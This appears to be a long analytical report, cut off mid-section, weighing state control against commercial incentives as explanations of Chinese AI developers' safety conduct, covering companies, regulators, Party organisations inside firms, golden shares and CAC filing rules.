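# State Control and Commercial Incentives as Predictors of Chinese AI Developers' Safety Conduct

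## Which decisions are to be predicted, and what would each explanation lead us to expect?

Chinese companies build many of the world's most capable AI models, including most of the strongest open-weight models. Open-weight developers publish a model's trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and change it. These companies work under a ruling party that decides what may appear on the Chinese internet. They also compete with each other and with American firms for users, money and engineers.

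A developer's safety conduct is what it does about the harms its models may cause: how it tests them, what safeguards it builds in, what it discloses, whether and how it releases them, how it staffs the work and how it responds to incidents. Under the state-control explanation, the best guide to this conduct is what party and government bodies demand and enforce. Under the commercial explanation, it is whatever raises the firm's revenue, funding, market share and reputation. Someone who wants Chinese models to stop helping with the design of a pathogen, for example, should appeal to officials in Beijing if the state-control explanation is right, but probably to the firms' customers, investors and foreign cloud partners if the commercial one is.

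### The companies

Nine developers matter most. The newsletter Interconnects surveyed their model work in 2025, and filings and press reports fill in who owns them.

- Alibaba, the listed e-commerce and cloud group, develops the Qwen models in its cloud division and has published open weights in a wide range of sizes.
- ByteDance, the privately held company behind Douyin and TikTok, has a research arm, Seed, whose open releases up to 2025 were mostly research models.
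- Tencent, the listed owner of WeChat, builds the Hunyuan models and has invested in several of the other eight firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun.
- Baidu, the listed search company, launched the chatbot Ernie Bot in 2023 and opened the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models in 2025.
- DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it, and it has put research ahead of its chatbot and its paid service.
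- Moonshot, which Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent and the state-owned operator China Mobile among its investors.
- Zhipu, or Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and sells models to businesses and public bodies. The computer scientist Tang Jie and the chairman Liu Debing control it, with Beijing city funds among the backers, according to The Star's *China AI unicorn Zhipu eyes IPO filing this year after DeepSeek’s success* (2025).
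- MiniMax sells video and character-chat apps as well as access to its models. Alibaba held 12.52% when the firm listed in Hong Kong, by the count in Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Pops in Hong Kong Debut* (2026).
- StepFun, which the former Microsoft vice-president Jiang Daxin founded in 2023, puts AI into phones and cars and took in nearly 500 million yuan in 2025, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). A Shanghai state investment company has backed it.

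None of the nine is a state-owned enterprise, but several have taken state money, and DeepSeek has recently taken much more. State investors put up about 27% of its second funding round in October 2026, against 2% of the first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of figures that the American outlet The Information obtained. All the second-round investors together hold 17.3% of the company, according to registration records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), so the state's stake from that round is under 5%, too small for control. Percentages may understate the Party's access, though, because some small state holdings carry special rights ("golden shares") and the Party has branches inside many private firms.

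Chinese AI developers differ more in their customers than in their owners. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By the figures in ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, telecom operators, most of them state-owned, and other public-sector clients supplied about 43% of Zhipu's revenue from models installed on customers' own machines in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax earned more than 70% of its US$79 million in 2025 revenue outside China, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The same national rules cover both companies' services in China, but a commercial explanation would predict visible differences in their conduct because their customers differ.

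### The state bodies

On content, these firms deal most with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, algorithms and generative AI. A company must file a chatbot with the CAC before offering it to the public, and this registration works much like an approval. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. This partly explains what the CAC looks for. A national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, turns the general rules into technical standards.

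Other government bodies can also influence AI developers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs industrial policy, the Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, the Ministry of Commerce controls exports, and the Ministry of Public Security polices networks. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, steers investment and has gained influence in AI since 2023. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that regulators including the NDRC had told several private technology firms to refuse American capital unless officials approved it first; a summary appears on 鉅亨網's *#階躍星辰 新聞*, a Taiwanese financial news page.

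Local governments are patrons as much as regulators. They run investment funds, hand out subsidies and compete to host successful companies. StepFun's case shows how much a company can depend on one official. On November 24, 2026, the Party's anti-corruption body announced an investigation of Shanghai's party chief, Chen Jining, who had championed the city's AI start-ups. Soon afterwards, StepFun suspended its plan to list in Hong Kong. *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report in which a source said that nearly every AI company in Shanghai had sought Chen's support. Reuters had not established wrongdoing by any of the companies.

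Asia Society finds no single Chinese body that both specialises in evaluating frontier risks and has authority across the ministries concerned. Frontier risks are the severe harms that the most capable models might cause: help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. The China AI Safety and Development Association describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but it is a network of existing institutions. Several of its members test models, though the network itself does not. The state therefore gives clear and frequent instructions on political content, while its guidance on frontier risks comes from several bodies, mostly in non-binding documents. Given this difference, the state-control explanation predicts strong safety conduct only where the state's demands are strong.

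### What *anquan* covers

Much confusion about Chinese AI safety comes from the word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. The same phrase can therefore refer to human control of AI, defence against hackers or the policing of political content. Jeff Ding, a political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, told Sixth Tone in *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) that policy documents and industry papers sometimes leave the intended meaning unclear.

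The standards the CAC issued in March 2025 are a good example. Developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, refresh them monthly and guard against 31 listed risks. A safety team in San Francisco would recognize some of these risks. However, a July 2025 analysis by the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, showed that violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. One set of sample questions, written with help from a body involved in drafting the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

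In December 2024 a group of leading Chinese developers signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, stresses its close resemblance to the commitments that companies worldwide made at a summit in Seoul that May. The China Media Project counters that ten of the 17 signatories also helped draft the CAC's standards, and concludes that the pledge, like those standards, probably puts political security first. That inference goes a little too far. A company can help draft a content standard because the regulator expects it to, and still mean something else when it promises to test for dangerous capabilities. The wording of the pledge cannot settle what the firms meant, so one has to look at which tests they ran.

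Some official mentions of *anquan* concern more than censorship. The September 2025 version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Ding also thinks that tools built for content control, such as the register of algorithms, could later help to regulate more dangerous systems. The statement "the state demands more *anquan*" therefore becomes a prediction only when somebody specifies which harm the demand concerns.

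### What each explanation would lead one to expect

Safety conduct comes in six kinds, and the two explanations suggest different patterns in each.

| Conduct | If state demands drive it | If commercial incentives drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Thorough on whatever regulators check, thin elsewhere | Thorough where buyers ask for results, shorter when a rival is about to launch |
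| Safeguards (what a model refuses) | Alike across firms, tightest on political topics | Different for different customers, looser wherever refusals lose users |
| Disclosure | Reports go to officials; the public sees what the rules require | Public reports where they help sales or a listing, silence on awkward results |
| Release, including open weights | Several firms change course together when policy changes | A challenger opens its weights to win users; a leader with something to sell closes them |
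| Staffing | Large compliance and content-review teams, few people on risks that officials do not raise | Teams grow with contracts and complaints and shrink in lean years |
| Response to incidents | Fast when officials complain | Fast when customers, investors or the press complain |

The state-control explanation would be less credible if firms openly ignored a known and enforced demand for long periods, if they commonly paid for safeguards no official had asked for, or if firms under identical rules behaved very differently depending on who their customers were. The commercial explanation would be less credible if firms kept up costly practices that no buyer, investor or journalist noticed, or if companies with very different businesses all changed course in the same month with no market event to explain it.

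Both explanations are easily stated so loosely that no evidence could refute them. All obedience could be called commercial, because a firm without a filing cannot sell its chatbot to the Chinese public, and everything a Chinese firm does could be called state control, because the state has allowed it. To keep the two explanations distinct, the threat of punishment and the need for permits have to count as state control, and commercial incentives have to include only what customers, investors and competitors would bring about by themselves. State-owned customers and investors can fit either category. China Telecom is acting commercially when it buys a model because it works well, but a state fund is exercising control when it makes its money conditional on a political filter. Outsiders often cannot tell which has happened.

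The state-control explanation also does not imply that more control brings more safety. Officials want China to lead in AI, and in some years that is their top priority. The Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle in which Beijing loosens control when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. It describes a permissive period from 2017 to early 2020, followed by a crackdown that lasted until late 2022, when ChatGPT alarmed officials and gave them a reason to loosen control. Since DeepSeek's R1 model appeared in January 2025, the signals have been mixed, because the technology looks strong while the economy looks weak. In a permissive phase, a firm that followed the state faithfully might well test less and release its models sooner.

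### Why the two are hard to pull apart

State pressure and commercial incentives often favor the same decision. According to Interconnects, Moonshot and StepFun, which had kept their models closed, began to publish weights after DeepSeek released R1. The timing fits a commercial explanation, because DeepSeek had just shown that open weights could win users worldwide. It also fits a political one, because China's leaders were inviting AI pioneers to high-level meetings and urging local governments to adopt the technology.

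Firms also comply before anyone gives an order. The Carnegie Endowment writes that many Chinese developers used to have wide latitude on frontier safety but may now hesitate to depart from norms that officials have never spelled out. If so, the absence of an order does not show that the state had no influence. But this reasoning can also be misused, because someone determined to find state influence everywhere can always claim that a firm guessed what officials wanted.

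Chinese authorities keep some orders secret. Zhejiang province reportedly screens investors before they can meet DeepSeek's leaders and has told headhunters not to recruit the company's staff, and some employees have reportedly handed in their passports. The public knows of these measures, and of the guidance on American capital, only because people talked to reporters. Outsiders don't know how many similar instructions never leaked, or whether any concerned safety testing.

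Companies also influence the rules they must follow. The CAC's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and outputs, a standard that no language model could meet. Scholars objected publicly, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the July 2023 version was milder. A firm that follows the final rule is obeying the state, but commercial pressure helped shape that rule. Counting all compliance as evidence of state control would overlook this influence.

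Other forces, such as founders' convictions, may matter more than either state control or commercial incentives. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang Wenfeng kept control of DeepSeek through its first funding round and repeatedly told investors that he remained committed to artificial general intelligence. A founder with that much control can publish a model, or decline to spend on safety, for his own reasons. If conviction explains a developer's conduct, we would expect that conduct to persist after both officials and customers have turned against it.

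Foreign governments also put pressure on these firms. American export controls limit the chips they can buy, and American officials have scrutinised Moonshot over alleged technology infringements, according to China Money Network, while the company negotiates with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi. A firm in that position has reasons to look responsible that have little to do with Beijing. Chinese developers also watch American laboratories closely. If they mostly copy them, their safety practices should follow American ones after a delay, whether those become stricter or looser, and we would expect a pledge roughly like the Seoul commitments.

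### Four tests

The most informative cases are those in which state control and commercial incentives favor opposite decisions. For example, foreign customers may want frank answers about Chinese politics while officials do not, or thorough testing for biological misuse may cost money while no regulator asks for it. The firm's decision in such a case is evidence against one of the explanations. These cases are fairly scarce, partly because companies work hard to avoid choosing in public.

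Another approach is to hold the firm constant and change the regulator. Most of the nine developers serve users both inside and outside China, and third parties host their open models abroad. The China Media Project asked three models a question in English about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, reaching DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, a third-party service, instead of DeepSeek's own app. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named no programmes and praised the government's cultural policy. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes but also used a good deal of official language. At least in DeepSeek's case, the slant appeared outside the company's own service, which suggests that it came from training and not from a filter on the Chinese service. This seems to support the state control explanation, but commercial incentives could also explain it, because training one model for the whole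 world is cheaper than training two. Identical state demands alone would also not produce the difference between Qwen3 and the other two models. The test is weak evidence for either explanation because it covered only three models and one question.

Timing also helps distinguish the explanations. If a firm changes its conduct soon after a new rule, an investigation or a summons from officials, and firms not subject to that intervention don't change theirs, the intervention probably caused the change. This comparison can mislead when firms see a rule coming and adapt early, because the rule then seems to have had no effect. It can also mislead because Beijing tends to intervene just after a large market event, as it did after ChatGPT, and that event may itself have changed firms' conduct.

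American firms provide the last comparison. They face similar competition without a ruling party, so behaviour common to both countries probably needs no Chinese political explanation. If developers in both countries trim their testing before a big launch, competition is the likely cause. The match is imperfect, and it has been getting worse. Chinese firms have fewer advanced chips and less access to foreign capital, and many of them are challengers, whereas the American firms are incumbents. The US government now intervenes too, so the American firms don't show how developers behave without state influence. Asia Society describes a June 2026 executive order requesting up to 30 days of access to developers' most capable models before release, and an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using one of Anthropic's models.

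### How much an observation should count

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should shift the balance between two explanations. Write S for the state-control explanation, C for the commercial one and E for something that a firm did. P(E | S) is the probability that the firm would do it if S were right. In its odds form the rule reads:

P(S | E) / P(C | E) = [P(S) / P(C)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | C)]

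The odds of one explanation over the other after an event equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the event's probability under the first explanation to its probability under the second. An event therefore changes the odds only if it was more likely under one explanation than the other.

All the numbers in this example are invented. An observer starts with no preference between S and C, so the odds are 1 to 1. A Chinese developer then adds a filter that stops its chatbot from discussing self-harm methods with teenagers. Officials want minors protected, so the chance of such a filter under S is 0.8. Parents and app stores want the same, so the chance under C is also 0.8. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 1. The filter is therefore no evidence about why the firm acted, even if it is valuable and the CAC praised it. The same would be true if both probabilities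 were 0.05 and the filter had surprised everyone.

Now suppose that the same firm keeps its political refusals in a product that it sells only abroad, although users complain. Suppose also that the chance of this is 0.6 if state control explains the firm's conduct (S) and 0.2 if commercial incentives do (C). The ratio is 3, which moves even odds to 3 to 1 in favour of S, or a probability of 75% if there is no other explanation. Then someone points out that a second training run would cost more than the lost customers are worth. That raises the probability under C to perhaps 0.5 and lowers the ratio to 1.2, so the firm's decision now favours S only slightly. Most real disagreements about these companies are over what a profit-seeking firm would do, which is a good reason to write such estimates down before looking at the outcome.

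The formula compares only the two explanations entered into it. If Liang's convictions or the habits of American laboratories explain an event better than either S or C, the odds between S and C can still shift greatly even though both are wrong. The odds may also differ by type of conduct, since whatever governs refusals about Taiwan need not govern the release of weights. When nine firms sign the same pledge in the same week, their decisions probably share one cause, so they are not nine independent observations. Multiplying the ratio by itself nine times would turn weak evidence into near-certainty.

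## What power does the Communist Party have inside private AI companies?

Regulators can influence an AI company from outside, with permits and penalties. The Party can also try to do so from inside, through a party organisation, which is a branch or committee of employees who belong to the Party. Whether this gives the Party control of the firm depends on who runs the organisation, whom it answers to and what it may decide, but some foreign analysts treat its existence as strong evidence of control.

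### How a party organisation comes about

The requirement for companies to set up party cells comes from the Party's constitution, not state law. Article 30 applies to any organisation with at least three party members, including private companies, as Almén and Carlsson explain in *The Chinese Communist Party's influence over businesses* (2025). Ma (2024) writes in *"Informal Regulation" of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building* that three to 50 members form a branch, 50 to 100 a general branch, and more than 100 a committee. Staff of a company with fewer than three members can share a joint branch with neighbouring firms. Ma adds that companies with three members and no branch have seldom faced punishment, especially if they attract no attention.

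The Party's constitution binds party members and party bodies but not companies, a gap the Company Law partly fills. The law's original version, in force from July 1994, required only that party activities in companies follow the Party's constitution. Later revisions added a duty, now in Article 18, for companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for those activities. The article gives the party organisation no role in running a private business. For state-owned firms, however, a revision in force since July 2024 writes the Party's leadership into national law, as Zeng (2024) notes in *Corporate Governance in China*.

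Party workers usually had to find out which employees were members and win over the owner before they could set up a branch, according to interviews with officials, party workers and business owners in Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Shandong between 2014 and 2022. They relied mostly on favours. One party worker found a doctor for a restaurant owner's sick son, and the owner readily helped her from then on. But one official said colleagues had harassed Walmart until it allowed a party organisation. Some owners seek a party organisation themselves. One listed company applied for a party committee in 2016, and a district official later saved it from heavy losses on its rental properties.

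Party members in the company elect the party secretary, although higher party bodies may designate one if they judge that conditions are not right for an election. Management usually has considerable influence over the choice. Cambridge Blog's *Has the Communist Party of China Increased Its Control over Private Corporations* (2022) argues that private owners have captured many branches, because the firm's management appoints and pays the people who run them. It cites a 2010 survey in which almost 70% of entrepreneurs who were party members were also the party secretaries of their own firms. According to an official count that Ma quotes, senior managers held the post in 76.7% of 722 important internet companies.

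Party cells in internet companies report to local Internet Sector Party Committees, which have no counterpart in industries such as textiles or cars. The local cyberspace administration leads these committees, and its director is also a deputy head of the local propaganda department. A party secretary at an AI developer therefore probably reports to the local arm of the CAC, the agency that approves the company's chatbot. Even a cell with no power over decisions could tell the regulator a lot about what the staff are doing.

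On paper, the Party has much less power in private companies than in state-owned ones, where the party organisation takes part in major decisions. In a private company, Article 33 of the Party's constitution gives the party organisation the tasks of carrying out party policy, overseeing compliance with the law, leading the trade union and promoting the firm's "healthy development". The organisation has no formal power to block a product. Party guidance from 2012 suggests that managers invite the party secretary to important meetings, which gives the secretary information but no vote. Zeng, who interviewed 41 lawyers and entrepreneurs, concludes that shareholders normally rule private companies and that the Party intervenes when it has a political reason.

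Some officials want the Party to have more power inside private companies. In September 2020 the Party's General Office called on its United Front departments, which manage relations with groups outside the Party, to "guide" private firms in improving their governance, according to the translation in CSIS's *The Chinese Communist Party Targets the Private Sector*. Two days later Ye Qing, a vice-chairman of the party-led business federation, said that party organisations should control personnel decisions and carry out audits. As of early 2025, according to Almén and Carlsson, no rule gave party organisations seats on private companies' boards.

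### How many companies have one?

Estimates of the share of private companies with a party organisation range from under half to over 90%, mostly because people count different things. Almén and Carlsson collect the two main series, one from the Party's Organisation Department and one from surveys by the business federation. Oster (2006) reported an older official claim in *China Communists Target Private-Sector Role*. Asia Times gives a figure for the largest firms, and Ma checked internet companies one by one.

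| Share | Year | Reported by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 85% | 2006 | Oster | Official claim for private firms with three or more party members |
| 73.1% | 2017 | Almén and Carlsson | Organisation Department's figure for private firms, probably including those that share a joint branch |
| 48% | 2018 | Almén and Carlsson | Business federation's survey of private firms |
| Over 92% | 2020 | Asia Times | The 500 largest private firms |
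| 85.4% | 2020 | Ma | 76 of the 89 private firms among the top 100 internet companies |

The 73% and 48% figures are both for China, one year apart. Asia Times suggests that joint branches explain the gap, and adds that most firms without a branch lack the three members needed to form one. Sayari, a business-data vendor, instead reads the survey figure as covering only eligible firms. That is hard to reconcile with the 85% that the Party claimed for eligible firms 12 years earlier, so the survey probably covers ineligible firms too. MacroPolo prefers the federation's surveys because they are more consistent than the Organisation Department's figures.

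*Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025) makes the least reliable claim, that private companies had 1.6 million party cells in 2023 and average coverage above 90%. The 1.6 million comes from an official bulletin that counts all enterprises, including state-owned ones. China had about 55 million registered private enterprises in May 2024. If each of the 1.6 million cells were in a different private firm, they would cover about 3% of these firms. To reach 90%, each cell would have to cover about 31. The same arithmetic suggests that the official 73% figure leaves out many small companies. A figure of 37% also circulates, but it matches neither main series, and nobody should rely on it without knowing its source.

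Ma's count is the most useful for assessing AI developers because it covers large internet companies. All of the top 30 had a party organisation. National averages would be a poor guide, since Sixth Tone reports that party organisations are less common in companies along the eastern seaboard, where most AI developers are.

### What researchers have found them doing

Company charters are one measure of the Party's formal position, and unlike party rules, they legally bind directors and shareholders. Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt studied the charters of listed companies in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021). Lin and Milhaupt found, according to Almén and Carlsson, that almost 90% of state-owned firms had party-building clauses between 2015 and 2018, compared with only 6% of private ones. They concluded that private firms used the clauses mainly to signal loyalty, without giving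 the Party an institutional role in management.

The 6% figure is out of date, as nearly half of listed private companies had such a clause by 2022. However, about 82% of those had only adopted the standard wording of the Company Law. The rest gave the Party wider powers, most often in finance (33% of amending firms) and least often in commerce (fewer than 8%). The spread of the clauses is therefore better evidence of pressure to show loyalty than of who makes decisions.

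Interviews at four private companies in Guangdong province in September 2023 showed that the party's role varied. At the electronics maker CVTE, about 1,700 of 6,000 employees were party members. Its party secretary was also its chief strategic resources officer, and other committee members managed personnel, risk control and the company's image. The party committee at Lion TCR, a biotechnology firm, included no top managers, and the firm's chief executive called the committee's function symbolic. At a family-owned tourism business, the party organisation mostly held study sessions and events.

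The fourth company, NetEase, is the closest to an AI developer. It is a large internet firm listed in New York and Hong Kong, with 30,000 employees and 1,331 party members. Its party secretary was one of twelve vice-presidents. The director of public affairs said that the party organisation had no influence on commercial decisions. Yet during two Party Congresses, a team guided by the party committee checked the company's news content against the Party's line and made more than 200 suggestions about news and advertising. Both accounts can be true if the Party cares about the news feed but not the rest of the business. But the managers were talking to foreign researchers about a sensitive subject, which makes their denials somewhat less reliable.

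Ma found a similar pattern in the top 100 internet companies. Firms that publish content, even small ones, nearly always had a party organisation. Most of the 13 firms with no public sign of one sold services such as data centres and recruitment. Another, the games company Kunlun, earned 70% of its revenue abroad. Ma suggests that such firms need the Party less and that the Party has less reason to press them. Only 18 of the 100 companies mentioned party work on their own websites. Ma relied on news reports for the others, so some of the 13 may have had an unpublicised branch.

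Ma describes this as bargaining. A company that accepts a party organisation gets easier bank loans and better access to officials. In return, it gives the Party information and some say over appointments. In 2015, for example, the microblogging platform Weibo set up a party committee under pressure from party bodies in Beijing and placed party members in content-moderation jobs. Ma thinks the Party gains more from the bargain, because it can start, change or end the process and companies have no legal means of holding it to account.

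How hard the Party pushes also depends on what an organisation needs from the state. Of 24 central party and government documents aimed specifically at newer organisations outside the state sector, 18 deal only with non-profits and similar bodies and five only with businesses. A non-profit can lose its registration or government contracts if it neglects party work, while businesses face no such condition when they register. If the same holds for AI developers, Zhipu, which has many public-sector clients, should be more exposed to party pressure than MiniMax, which earns most of its money abroad. This prediction is tentative because MiniMax also runs chat apps, and content attracts the Party's attention.

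Statistical studies suggest that party organisations can change how a company behaves. One study that Almén and Carlsson review, covering 2004 to 2015, found that private firms with a party organisation manipulated their reported earnings less, particularly if the chief executive was a party member. Others they review link party branches to better social insurance and more secure jobs. These findings are mostly correlations, and large firms are more likely to have a branch in the first place. Even if the branches did cause these differences, the studies concern matters that officials already watch, and none measured product safety or the testing of AI models.

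### Golden shares and state investors

A golden share gives the state rights out of proportion to the size of its investment. The Party proposed the device in 2013 for media companies that were selling off state holdings, and officials later extended it to private technology firms. ByteDance is the best-documented case. In 2021 its main Chinese entity sold a 1% stake to a wholly government-owned company, which gained the right to appoint one of the entity's three directors. The seat went to Wu Shugang, a party official. Almén and Carlsson write that he received authority over content on ByteDance's Chinese media platforms.

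Von Carnap also lists confirmed special rights at Shenzhen Yayue Technology, a Tencent subsidiary, and Guangzhou Antler Information Technology, which belongs to Alibaba. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, trace stakes in Tencent and Alibaba subsidiaries to the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC controls. The rights can include a board seat, a veto over investments or senior appointments, and control over content, but companies rarely publish the terms. Opinions differ on how much influence a board seat gives. One representative of a Swedish company told Almén and Carlsson that a single director is only one voice among others. That seems right for ordinary business decisions, but less so when the director has specific authority over content.

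These rights apply to particular subsidiaries, and nobody has shown publicly that they extend to the teams that train models. Cheng and Lim find no state equity in Alibaba Cloud, which develops Qwen, and there is no public evidence that Wu's authority covers ByteDance's research arm, Seed.

Ordinary state shareholdings also tend to be small. Cheng and Lim examined 15 companies that the science ministry had named "AI national champions" and found an average state stake of 6.17% at the end of 2024. Ten had no state stake. Without the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision, in which the state held 41.6%, the average falls to about 3.6%. Their table generally covers only the parent company, so it shows zero for Tencent despite the golden share in a subsidiary. It omits ByteDance and all five start-ups.

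Even a minority stake can give a state investor a say in a company's strategy. When the state-owned operator China Mobile invested in the speech-recognition company iFlytek, it gained a board seat and a place on a new strategy committee that advises on major investments and research priorities. China Mobile has also invested in Moonshot, but whether it has similar rights there is not public. A state investor could plausibly use such a board committee to ask about safety testing or to press for a faster launch.

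Cheng and Lim look at the state as a regulator and buyer as well as an investor. As buyers, government bodies restrict how companies may use official data, so firms often train on other material. As regulators, local governments steer companies with subsidies and sometimes with leniency. Baidu's close relationship with the state meant looser oversight in Wuhan, which let the company run fully driverless taxis commercially in 2022 although no national law settled who was liable for accidents. Baidu had more than 400 of them there by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian.

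Cheng and Lim conclude that the relationship is collaborative and not necessarily autocratic. Their evidence supports this fairly well for investment and industrial policy, but less well for political content, where the state has sought special rights. They acknowledge that public documents cannot reveal every channel of influence.

### Political posts and limits on travel

Many technology executives also hold political posts. Robin Li of Baidu has sat in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the top advisory body, and Pony Ma of Tencent has sat in the National People's Congress, the legislature. Party organisations help choose such people. In early 2020, for example, Shenzhen's internet-sector Party committee recommended 17 entrepreneurs for seats at various levels.

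These posts give executives something to lose, but also a way to lobby. Li used his to argue for rules that would help driverless cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily, and Ma submitted more than 50 proposals, according to Cheng and Lim. A seat alone is therefore poor evidence for the state-control explanation, since an executive with purely commercial motives would want one too.

The reported measures at DeepSeek, including surrendered passports and the screening of investors, involve much more direct power. Officials can impose them without a party branch or a share in the company. They probably want to keep people and knowledge in China. The measures might affect safety conduct, because researchers who cannot travel have fewer chances to learn from foreign safety teams, but nobody has shown that they changed a test or a safeguard.

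### What is documented at the AI developers

Party organizations at the older companies are reasonably well documented. Alibaba set up a party branch in 2000 and Baidu in 2005; Baidu's became a committee in 2011. Ma puts Alibaba's party membership at 3,300 in 2018, while von Carnap counts more than 7,000 members in 200 cells. Von Carnap also lists Tencent and ByteDance as having party cells.

Little is known about the party's power inside DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun, beyond the fact that several have state investors. None of the studies above identifies a party organisation at any of the five, and none of the companies is on von Carnap's list of confirmed golden shares.

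Some or all of the five probably have party organisations, since a company with three party members must have one and sizeable Chinese companies are likely to employ that many. They are absent from the literature partly because it is old. Moonshot and StepFun did not exist when the ranking that Ma used came out in 2020. But no one has documented these branches or described what they do, so it would be a mistake to write about "the Party's cell at DeepSeek" as an established fact.

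### Does a party organisation change safety decisions?

A party organisation can affect safety only if it is active and its secretary hears about a planned test or release before managers decide on it. The secretary must also want something different from what the managers want, and the managers must give way. The research above offers some support for the earlier conditions at some companies, but very little evidence that managers give way, especially where the secretary and the manager are the same person.

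If nearly every large internet company has a party organisation, having one also cannot explain why some developers test their models more carefully than others. Under the rule for weighing evidence set out earlier, the existence of a branch would then leave the odds unchanged. More useful evidence would be a change in testing soon after a company founded a branch, or a difference in testing between companies whose party secretaries attend release meetings and those whose secretaries organise staff activities.

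There appears to be no documented case in which a party organisation changed an AI developer's testing, safeguards or decision to release a model. The nearest examples all concern what the public reads: NetEase's checks during the Party Congresses, Weibo's moderators, and the ByteDance director's authority over content, which came from a shareholding. The ride-hailing company Didi recruited party members as role models for passenger safety, which Almén and Carlsson see partly as a way to placate the authorities. No example involves biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control.

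Defenders of the state-control explanation can reasonably reply that informal influence works through conversations and, as Ma argues, leaves few hints for outsiders. Johnson (2023), in *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, takes the strongest view, that Chinese firms are "no longer private in any meaningful sense". He gives less weight to the branches than to the Party's disciplinary apparatus, which can investigate individuals. An executive who fears an investigation may do what the Party wants without being told. But Johnson concedes that nobody can independently verify much of the online material he relies on.

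The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against routine Party intervention in safety decisions than against rare intervention. Suppose, for illustration, that each intervention has a one-in-ten chance of becoming public. If there had been only one, we would hear nothing 90% of the time. If there had been ten, and each had leaked or stayed secret independently, the chance of hearing nothing would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. Secrecy at one company may go with secrecy at the others, which would raise that number. Ma's own examples from Weibo, however, show that some informal influence does become visible.

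When the Party wants something badly, it also has other tools, such as regulation. Alibaba had one of the oldest party organisations in the industry and a founder who was a party member, yet when its interests clashed with the leadership's in 2020 and 2021, regulators stopped its affiliate's share sale and fined the company 18.28 billion yuan. The branches still pose a risk. One person whom Almén and Carlsson interviewed expected a company's party organisation to expand suddenly if the company's work became critical to the Party, and frontier AI is an obvious candidate.

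## What do China's AI rules require of developers, and what do they leave to them?

Regulation is easier to study than a party branch because most of the rules are public. China has no comprehensive AI law. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the social enterprise Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, reports that three groups of legal scholars have drafted one, but that two articles in state media argued in April 2026 against passing such a law now. Developers' binding duties come from narrower regulations, most of which the CAC wrote or co-wrote, and technical standards set the numerical thresholds.

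### One chatbot, from training data to launch

The main obligations for a company offering a new chatbot to the Chinese public come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. The measures require lawful sources for training data, consent for the use of personal information, and clear instructions for the people who label the data. Article 4 sets the aims that the finished service must meet. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) summarises these as upholding core socialist values, avoiding discrimination, dealing fairly in business, respecting individuals' rights, and being adequately transparent and reliable.

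Two older regulations also apply. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, created a national algorithm registry. A company whose algorithm could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register it, with a self-assessment, within ten working days of starting the service. This criterion is vague enough to cover nearly any public chatbot. Rules on "deep synthesis", the use of algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound and video, took effect in January 2023. They extended the registry to firms that supply the technology to others, and they require providers to verify users' identities and label output that could mislead the public.

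Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The filing follows the 2022 rules, so read literally, it could come after launch. In practice, the CAC runs a second, stricter filing for generative AI, which a company must complete before it opens its chatbot to the public. The company applies through its provincial cyberspace administration and submits its assessment report, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Provincial officials check these and may test the model themselves before the application goes to the national CAC. An app that calls another company's filed model needs only a lighter local registration, so the companies that train models do most of the compliance work.

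Since September 2025, the chatbot's output has also needed labels, both visible notices and hidden data in the file that identifies its origin. The technical standard for these labels is mandatory, according to a compliance guide from Tech Jack Solutions. Once the chatbot is running, the company must stop any illegal output it discovers, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities.

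### What the company has to test

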